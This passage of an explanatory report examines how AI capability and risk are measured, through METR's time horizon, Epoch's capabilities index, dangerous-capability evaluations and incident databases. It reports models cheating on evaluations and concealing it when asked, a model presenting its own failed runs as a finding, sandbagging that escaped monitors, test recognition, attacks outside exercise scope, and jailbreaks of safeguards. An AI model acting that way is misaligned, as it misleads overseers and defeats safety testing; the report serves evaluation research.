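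Other evidence points to a gap but doesn't show how large it is. Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that score highest on its index, on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's tasks have to be checkable by a program, and models have become particularly good at this kind of work. Developers train models with reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics problems, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Training a model this way to choose a promising research direction is much harder, because the result may take months to appear and people may disagree about it.

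The November update therefore included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. METR (2026) had already used a set of such arguments when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release.

Models are improving here too. METR rated the evaluation designs from recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But these are verbal grades from a small group of experts, and they seem hard to turn into a curve. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said much more work was needed.

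A headline indicator based on checkable tasks gives comparable numbers but leaves out some of the abilities that matter most for automating AI research. Tasks graded by judgement cover those abilities better, but their scores depend on who grades them.

### Who can influence the number

METR is better placed than the World Bank was, because the companies whose models it tests don't own it, and it runs the tests itself. It keeps most of its tasks private so that models don't learn the answers in training. It also looks for "reward hacks", in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR finalises the scores. For capable models, the published horizon therefore depends partly on human decisions about what counts as cheating.

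A developer could still raise its models' time horizon by training them heavily on tasks similar to METR's. This would be hard to distinguish from ordinary product development, since companies want models that write good code anyway. The horizon would rise faster than general ability without anyone breaking a rule, much as countries improved their Doing Business rank by reforming whatever the World Bank measured.

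METR also depends on companies for early access to models. It was not paid for its tests of Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Companies have less influence over the time horizon series because METR measures public models, and its policy is to publish any estimate for them that it is confident in.

### One part of the hazard

Kwa and colleagues link the time horizon to risk because a model that can carry out long, complex tasks alone could in principle develop weapons or copy itself beyond human control. The link is strongest for cyberattacks and for AI that speeds up AI research, because METR's tasks come from cybersecurity and machine learning as well as general software work. It is much weaker for biological weapons, which require laboratory skills that no software task tests.

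Even for cyberattacks, the horizon measures only what a model can do. It doesn't reflect whether the model refuses harmful requests, whether anyone can download it and remove its safeguards, or whether it pursues goals of its own. Like training compute, it leaves out exposure and vulnerability.

METR doesn't treat the horizon as a measure of risk when it assesses particular models. To assess Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, METR (2026) relied mainly on one demanding machine-learning task and on information from Anthropic, including an interview with a researcher. It judged full automation of AI research unlikely but was uncertain. For a broader view, it refers readers to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on much more internal information.

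The 50% level has no special connection to harm either. A company that hands its accounts to a model needs it to be right nearly every time, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only a low success rate. The model in the earlier example, with a horizon of 8 hours, completes 23% of 32-hour tasks. If its attempts were independent, five tries would raise the chance of at least one success to 73%. In practice they would help much less, because a model that fails at a task once usually fails at it every time. Two models with the same time horizon can therefore benefit differently from repeated attempts, depending on how consistently they fail at the same tasks.

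## The Epoch Capabilities Index: merging many tests into one score

METR had to write longer tasks because models were completing the ones it had. Models reach the top scores on most AI tests sooner than that. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest level of the research-level mathematics test FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It also scored 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. Replacing such a test with a harder one starts a new series of scores, and older models would probably score close to zero on the new test.

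The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one long series. It has no maximum score, and Epoch AI can add new tests as models master the old ones.

### How the index joins tests

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

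In the index, each AI model has one capability score, and each test has one difficulty score and one slope. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on that test. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, a programming test with a slope of 0.08, and about 13 more on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

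Here is an invented example with two models and two tests, both with a slope of 0.1:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 27% |
| Model B | Not taken | 73% |

Under the formula, a model that scores 73% is 10 points above the test's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is 10 points below it. Model A's results therefore put the hard test 20 points above the easy one. Model B is 10 points above the hard test, so it is 20 points more capable than Model A. The formula also predicts that Model B would score 95% on the easy test, which it never took.

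In practice, nobody knows the slopes in advance, and three scores would be too few to estimate them. Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from the results of about 200 models. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes contain little information.

The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 20 points is the difference between a leading model of June 2024 and one of August 2025. A score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more capability than a score of 130, just as 23 °C isn't 15% hotter than 20 °C.

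Unlike in most composite indices, nobody sets the weights by hand, but the choice of tests still affects the ranking. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics tests alone, but on software engineering tests it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. An index with more software tests might have put Fable 5.1 first.

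### Revisions to old scores

Because Epoch estimates all the scores together, new results can change the scores of old models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1 had risen from 164 to 166 by 23 October. Revisions can also reverse the order of two models. In an analysis of models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. In data from September 2026, they were at 153.1 and 153.3. Both differences were well within the margins of error, so neither ranking was firm.

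On 4 November 2026, Epoch switched the index to a Bayesian model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the new version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. But it can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out that this choice affects the results. On a test with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% puts a model 69 points above the test's difficulty, and 99.99% would put it 92 points above. A model's other scores dilute the effect, but saturated tests can still distort the index, even though it was designed to stay useful after individual tests saturate.

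### The record and the acceleration

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 two days after its release on 9 November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later.

Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The estimate comes from a straight line fitted to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release. A similar line through the best non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year. The reasoning-model line implied a score of 168 for a record-setting model in mid-November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range, about five months ahead of the trend. But Epoch had changed its method since making the projection, so part of the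 difference may not be real progress.

An earlier Epoch analysis looked for a change in the growth rate without assuming that reasoning models had caused it. Using 17 record scores from December 2021 to December 2025, it tested 5,000 possible dates for the change. The best fit was April 2024, with growth of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. Epoch then repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data to measure the uncertainty. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

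That whole interval falls before the first reasoning models came out, but the timing may still be compatible with the usual explanation. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that reasoning models had brought both a sudden jump in scores and faster growth. A trend line that can bend but not jump would have to start bending before the jump to reach the higher scores.

### Is a point always the same size?

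The index only has to rank models correctly to show which is more capable, but showing that progress has doubled in speed also requires a point to represent the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that this is true, at least in theory, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

This is hard to defend because the formula sets the size of a point. On every test, it treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%. The scores can't show that these gains are equal. A different curve might fit them about as well and give nearly the same ranking, but with different distances between the models. IQ has the same problem. The gap between 100 and 115 equals the gap between 130 and 145 because testers fit the results to a bell curve. The psychologist Joel Michell has long criticised his field for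 assuming that such traits are quantities without testing whether they are.

The choice of scale can change how progress looks. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, gaining 14 points in a year means 2.8 doublings, which multiplies the time horizon about sevenfold. The same progress therefore looks steady on a graph of the index but explosive on a graph of the time horizon, and we can't tell from the graphs which impression is right.

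Both measures also sped up in 2024, but this may not confirm that progress accelerated, because they could share a flaw. Around that time, developers were training models to reason through mathematics and code, and researchers were writing many new tests of those skills. If the new tests are especially sensitive to what the new models had learned, the index would rise faster even if general ability did not.

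Something similar could have happened to the time horizon as models moved from METR's very short tasks to its longer ones. A long task usually requires many steps to go right. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 98% per step, that rises to 67%. A small improvement in per-step reliability therefore raises the success rate much more on long tasks than on short ones.

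The WeirdML results are a partial check because they come from one test rather than a changing mixture. Epoch found no acceleration there, as one would expect if the flaw were real. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. Models also get only five attempts and no outside tools on WeirdML, conditions that developers haven't focused on in recent training. Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

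A scale can be useful before anyone has proved that its units are equal. People relied on thermometers long before physicists could say what temperature was, partly because thermometers containing different liquids gave similar readings. The index has some similar support because it broadly agrees with METR's measurements, but tests of AI models are much less independent of each other than mercury and alcohol thermometers are.

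Many practical questions also depend only on how models rank. In August 2026, an updated version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 155.2, about what GPT-5.2 Pro had scored the previous December. DeepSeek was therefore about eight months behind on these tests, and stretching or squeezing the scale would not change that. A lag in months is also easier to understand than a difference in points. The claim that progress has nearly doubled in speed deserves less confidence, because it depends on a point representing the same gain in capability anywhere on the scale.

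### Top models at work in Epoch's office

Epoch has compared the index with how well models do its own staff's work, which is closer to ordinary employment. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find background information and use tools as an employee would (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to each other's work, and a model had to meet all of them before Epoch would consider handing over the task.

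The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. They may have met the easier requirements first, so this doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to replacing anyone. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 put far too much information in a chart, although it had many examples of Epoch's style to work from.

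The index's two leaders, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short in Hong's November test too. The best performers in October were also near the top of the index, so the results don't show that it ranks models wrongly. They do show that an employer can't judge from even a record score whether a model is good enough for a job. The results are weak evidence about work in general, because they cover only 11 tasks from one organisation, graded by its own staff.

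The work test may also be hard to continue as a series. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score will understate how much they have improved.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept. When the index launched, the best agent completed 2.5%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, partly because of better supporting software. Fable 5 was less than 5 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on Epoch's index but completed almost twice as many projects. GPT-5.5 was a point ahead of Opus 4.8 on Epoch's index but completed fewer projects.

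Even a high score on freelance projects would not show that AI could take over whole occupations. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests and found their tasks too well defined and self-contained for that.

### How developers can raise their scores

A developer can train a model specifically for the kinds of question that appear in well-known tests, and Epoch acknowledges that it may overestimate some models as a result. A model may also have seen the actual test questions during training, which researchers call contamination. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI (2024) checked for this by writing more than a thousand new school mathematics problems to match a popular test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but many of the leading models scored about the same.

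Private questions help only if developers can't get them. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath problems and had access to most of them, as Epoch acknowledged after criticism in January 2025. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders can't check.

Companies can also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The researchers found that the site let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Training on such data could improve results on a related test by up to 112%. The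 site's operators disputed parts of the study, and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies.

Choosing the best of many results raises a score even if all the versions are equally good. If each of 27 versions has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

Epoch's index excludes leaderboards like Chatbot Arena because its formula needs scores between 0% and 100%. It includes some results reported by developers, which Epoch admits may be cherry-picked. To limit this problem, Epoch runs many tests itself and collects other results from independent groups that publish them whether or not a model does well. The tests themselves can also be flawed. When Epoch examined eight benchmarks in October, it approved one, judged three to be flawed and had too little information to assess the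 other four.

Outsiders can check even less when a company runs the whole calculation. Anthropic's own version of the index includes internal tests, so it can't be compared directly with Epoch's. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6. The choice of starting point more than doubled the estimate, and nobody without the internal tests could check either figure.

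### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Even a perfect measure of capability would cover only part of the hazard. Many safety tests do little to cover the rest, because Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that models' rankings on them track general capability. They combined dozens of models' results on standard capability tests into a single score for each model, much as Epoch does, and compared it with the same models' results on safety tests. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability improvements as progress on safety.

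They also found that models with higher general scores knew more that could help someone make a weapon, which supports using a capability index as a rough indication of this hazard. The index is less useful for judging whether a model behaves safely. Desai and colleagues later found that safety tests often disagree with each other, which suggests that general capability doesn't fully explain safety scores, since the tests would agree if it did.

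Like the time horizon, the index doesn't account for a model's safeguards or whether anyone can download it. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best downloadable model in October scored about as well on cybersecurity tests as the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, companies and governments have roughly half a year after a new hacking ability first appears in a closed model before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

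## Dangerous-capability evaluations: closest to the harm, hardest to publish as a series

Dangerous-capability evaluations test directly for abilities such as helping someone grow a virus or shut down a power company. Epoch's index can show that models are becoming more capable, but not whether they have these abilities. AI companies run the evaluations before they release a model, and specialist firms and governments run their own. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested more than 30 leading systems in its first two years.

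Most of the tests concern biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, or autonomy. In autonomy tests, evaluators check for abilities a model would need to escape human control, such as copying itself onto new computers.

### Questions, tasks and trials

The simplest evaluation is a set of questions. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for more than 280 open-ended biology questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Experts, mostly with doctorates, scored 38%. Models passed that level in early 2024, and by 2025 the best scored roughly 61%. Evaluators can run a question set on every new model within hours, but answering questions about an experiment doesn't show an ability to carry it out.

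In agent tasks, a model gets tools and has to finish a job. For one such task, AISI built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over fully, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The task is easier than a real attack because the models started with access to the network and nobody was defending it.

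AISI tests self-replication with similar tasks, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%. The tasks are simplified, and models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves and keeping the copy running.

Controlled trials come closest to the harm because they measure what a model adds to a person's abilities. AISI asked people without the relevant expertise to write a laboratory protocol for work with viruses. Those using AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

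An odds ratio is easy to misread because the same ratio can describe very different numbers of people who could do something dangerous. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group succeeded. If only 2% of the internet group had succeeded, it would mean about 9%.

In Anthropic's (2026) virology trial, people using Claude Mythos Preview wrote protocols with an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 11.6 for people with only the internet, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the results. These counts don't show how many participants could have carried out the work. AISI has some evidence on that, since novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

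Trials would be hard to repeat as a regular series. Testing each model requires new participants, since people learn from doing the task once. The comparison group changes too, because what a novice can find on the internet is different every year.

### How companies turn scores into thresholds

In a safety framework, an AI company sets out how it will respond as its models become more dangerous. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) say in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the company should first decide how much risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. It should then choose a key risk indicator, such as a score on a biology test, and set a threshold for it. If a model reaches that threshold, the safeguards must meet their own threshold, such as a minimum number of hours an expert would need to get past them. If the safeguards can't meet it,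 the company should pause development or release.

Real frameworks are much vaguer. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words like "severe". Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so whether a model was acceptable could depend on what others had released.

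Aviation and nuclear power are demanding standards for such a young industry, and Stelling and colleagues judged what companies had written rather than what they did. But a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Companies may also have a reason to stay vague, because precise promises are easier to break and California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating the framework it wrote.

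OpenAI's recent decision on cyberattack capabilities shows how much judgement a threshold can involve. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level. The following month, it concluded in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* that Astra had reached it. One way for a model to qualify is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

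OpenAI's experts gave Astra up to 64 helper agents and told it to attack a widely used browser. In 29 hours it built a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. The security firm Irregular also tested Astra and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two groups used different targets and probably different amounts of computing, so both results may be right, but they would support different answers about whether the model had crossed the dangerous-capability threshold.

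Comparing thresholds between companies is harder still. In biology, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a lower level for known weapons and a higher one for new weapons, but they define these levels differently. OpenAI's "High" level concerns a novice pursuing a known pathogen, and its "Critical" level concerns an expert pursuing a novel one. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels cover chemical as well as biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns whether a model could replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need.

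The evidence for the higher levels is also very different. OpenAI gave Astra four prediction tasks based on laboratory data:

| What the model predicts | Measure | Indicative threshold | Astra's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered viral shells package correctly | Rank correlation | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| How mutations change a protein's function | Share of variation explained | 0.60 | 0.40 |
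| Which viruses enter which animals' cells | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus of bacteria evolves | Prediction error (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra fell short of all four thresholds. OpenAI describes them as preliminary and says most were difficult to set. It based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

Anthropic relied mainly on expert opinion when it decided that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with the decision but points out that it may have depended on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. Anthropic disclosed no independent check of the decision. The opinions of three experts cannot be plotted on the same axis as a correlation of 0.53.

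Even within one company, the levels are too coarse for a graph. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had CB-1 capabilities and did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A chart of thresholds would show a flat line, even though the company had become less confident in its judgment.

### Tests that wear out

AISI has come closest to publishing a series. Using METR's method, it estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

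By then the test had little room left to measure improvement. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. METR's time horizon had the same problem. Easier cyber tasks had stopped distinguishing between models even earlier, since every leading model had fully solved AISI's basic ones by February 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

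Companies often replace such tests from one model to the next. For Astra, OpenAI retired three cyber tests and two biology tests. Saturation was one reason. Another was a flaw in one biology test, in which a model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of the model worked out from the name of a software variable that exactly one would. OpenAI was right to drop the test, but later models can't be compared with earlier ones on it.

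What a test measures can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI changed the scoring and software for ExploitBench between its last two major models, which slightly raised the results. It also suspects Astra's perfect score is inflated because the model may have seen some of the old vulnerabilities in training. On a new internal test with 22 targets, nearly all with undisclosed flaws, Astra succeeded on 10 and its predecessor on one.

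### How hard the testers try

A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort and tools that testers use to bring out its full ability. AISI limits each attempt in its cyber series to 2.5 million tokens to compare old and new models on equal terms. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that this limit understates what the most capable models can do. Raising it to 50 million tokens increased their estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

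Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the higher limit, which would shorten AISI's earlier estimate of the doubling time from 4.7 months to about 2.9. A fixed token limit therefore makes progress look slower, which most of the errors in METR's human times don't do.

If testers keep the computing budget low, they can compare models over many years, but they increasingly understate what the newest models can do. If they raise the budget whenever models improve, the series mixes the effects of better models and larger budgets. AISI recommends reporting how performance changes with the budget instead of giving a single score. For a public indicator, a budget fixed in dollars might be a reasonable compromise, because it would show what an attacker with a given amount of money could do as computing gets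 cheaper.

Better software around a model has a similar effect. Two weeks of work on the tools and instructions that AISI gave one model raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved set-up also used only about 13% as many tokens as a basic one to reach the same performance.

A result can therefore go out of date while the model stays the same. A score from January may understate what people can do with the same model in July, whereas Keeling's CO2 reading for March 1958 is still correct. Companies also update models after release. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed both of AISI's simulated networks. Events outside the tests can also change a risk assessment. Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of disclosures about how models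 had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Results too dangerous to publish

NOAA publishes even the CO2 readings it rejects. Dangerous-capability testers can't be as open, because a detailed biology test could serve as a guide to making a weapon, and an unpublished software flaw is useful to criminals until somebody fixes it. AISI withholds details of its high-risk tasks and doesn't name the models in its trends report. OpenAI keeps its biological attack scenarios private and didn't name the browser Astra attacked.

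Even harmless tests need some secrecy, which is why METR keeps most of its tasks private. But outsiders then can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or an easier test. OpenAI showed its scenarios to selected third parties, which is probably the most anyone can expect in biology. A public series would need a trusted body that keeps the tests secret and publishes only the scores and a notice whenever it changes a test.

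### Models that recognise the test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. This has become more common, though the rate depends heavily on the test. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra and found such remarks in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for the previous model. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, put Astra in scenarios designed to bring out deception and found such remarks in 41% of samples, or 51% when the model reasoned for as long as possible.

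These figures cover only what models write down. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that tests and real use appeared largely distinguishable in Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations.

The main worry about a capability indicator is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. It wouldn't need to do much worse to fall below a threshold. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 156 questions about laboratory errors and an indicative threshold of 36.4%, a score that only the top fifth of its 12 experts reached. Astra scored 48.4%. If a model with that ability deliberately failed a quarter of the questions it could answer, it would score 36.3%, just below the threshold.

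So far there is little sign that models sandbag, or underperform on purpose, without being told to. AISI used an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning about doing so. In a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently, but Anthropic has seen only modest effects of this kind. Models can sandbag when told to, however, and OpenAI found that Astra could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch it. The lack of detected cases is therefore weaker evidence that models aren't sandbagging than it was for earlier models.

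Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous. In AISI's simulations of difficult cybersecurity exercises, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise, but it often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nobody would be harmed, the result is weaker evidence of how it would act in the real world.

Testers respond partly by making tests more realistic. OpenAI replayed tasks from real work and checked how realistic the replays were by asking another model to choose between the original record and the replay. That model picked the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Evaluators also read models' written reasoning and train small programs, called probes, to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. AISI found that probes worked well on small models, but both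 methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task.

Cheating, which METR also looks for, creates the opposite error. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models searching the internet for solutions or probing the scoring software. Every model AISI checked tried this, in 7.8% to 14.1% of cyber test runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI staff review the records by hand before publishing capability results, which slows testing. Asking the models whether they cheated can't replace this review, because their answers didn't reliably disclose it.

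### Before or after safeguards

Like the time horizon and Epoch's index, a pure capability score leaves out safeguards, such as a model's refusals and the company's filters. But many published scores mix the two. Astra's score of 48.4% on laboratory errors counts refusals as failures, and adjusting for them raises it to 63.5%. To avoid this, companies also test "helpful-only" versions, trained not to refuse.

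Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 scored far above an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, on tests of skills such as exploiting software flaws. When Fable 5's filters detect a cybersecurity request, they pass it to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on those requests. An indicator of hacking ability would therefore have jumped if it tracked the underlying model, but barely risen if it tracked safeguarded models.

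Safeguards can improve quickly. AISI measured how long an expert needed to find a reliable way to get answers about biological misuse from two systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes and the second more than 7 hours. Hours of expert effort would be easy for the public to understand, but the measure is unstable. The 10-minute attack used a method that was already public, so publishing a new attack can cut the time for a well-defended system from hours to minutes until the company fixes the weakness. AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, and the strongest protections mainly cover biology.

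A public number should therefore measure capability without safeguards, and the state of the safeguards should be reported separately. This would overstate the immediate danger from a well-protected model, and the headline figure would give its developer no credit for protecting it. But safeguards can fail suddenly, and they offer little protection once a model with similar abilities can be downloaded, because users can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any filters.

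The same graph could include a second line for the best downloadable model. Its score before safeguards is close to the capability an attacker can already use, while the best closed model's score shows what may soon be available to everyone. On cyber tasks, AISI put the best downloadable model 4 to 7 months behind the best closed model in 2026, close to Epoch's estimate and down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

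## Incident counts: what they record and what they miss

Incident counts record harm that AI has reportedly caused or nearly caused. Unlike dangerous-capability evaluations, they don't depend on assumptions about how test results carry over to the real world. A rise in accidents is also easier to understand than a rise in Epoch's index. But an incident is counted only if somebody notices it, realises that AI was involved and reports it.

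### Three counts from two collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive built mostly from news stories. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They combine all articles about one event into a single record. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) shows that record numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025.

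OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is automated. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, and AI models classify the roughly 1,000 events that concern AI, according to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Events that led to harm are "incidents", and those that could plausibly lead to harm are "hazards". The monitor's total includes both.

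The third count, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker, uses language models to sort AIID's records by cause, type of risk and severity (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). It adds no new incidents, so a trend that appears in both the tracker and AIID is a single piece of evidence.

| Count | What it includes | Latest total | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harms and near harms, chosen by editors | 1,618 (July 2026) | 148 in three months |
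| OECD monitor | Harms and possible future harms in the news, chosen by AI models | About 19,533 (1 December 2026) | About 3,175 in 20 weeks |
| MIT tracker | AIID's records, with added classifications | Depends on AIID | Depends on AIID |

### Why one total is twelve times the other

OECD's monitor adds about 22 entries a day and AIID adds fewer than two. This is partly because the OECD monitor uses software, which can read far more news than AIID's few editors, but the two also count different things. Of 17 entries that the OECD monitor dated 1 December 2026, six were hazards. One was a forecast that advanced AI could reduce the value of assets by up to $500 trillion, and another was a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. AIID's rules would normally exclude both because nothing harmful had happened.

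The monitor also seems to count some events twice. Two entries on that day appear to cover the same breach of Canadian government networks, and one of them combines it with a British test on a simulated network. The OECD acknowledges that articles published more than four days after an event will probably be counted as a separate event. AIID's editors would add a later article or lawsuit to the original record.

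*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, so neither total is simply wrong. The paper offers a working definition but describes it as not ready for practical use. A headline indicator would need a single definition that stays the same. OECD replaced its older classification software with language models in November 2024 and is reprocessing earlier entries to match. AIID's figures for past years also keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes. NOAA revised its old CO2 readings too, but by a fraction of one part per million, whereas a search through old newspapers can add any number of AI incidents to a past year.

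### How a count can triple while harm stays flat

A simple model separates what happened from what the databases recorded:

recorded incidents = true incidents × chance of detection × chance of reporting

Detection means that somebody notices the harm and recognises AI's part in it. The chance of reporting is the chance that a detected incident then reaches the database. Here is an invented example:

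| | True incidents | Detected | Reported, if detected | Combined chance | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 25% | 20% | 5% | 50 |
| Later year | 1,000 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 150 |

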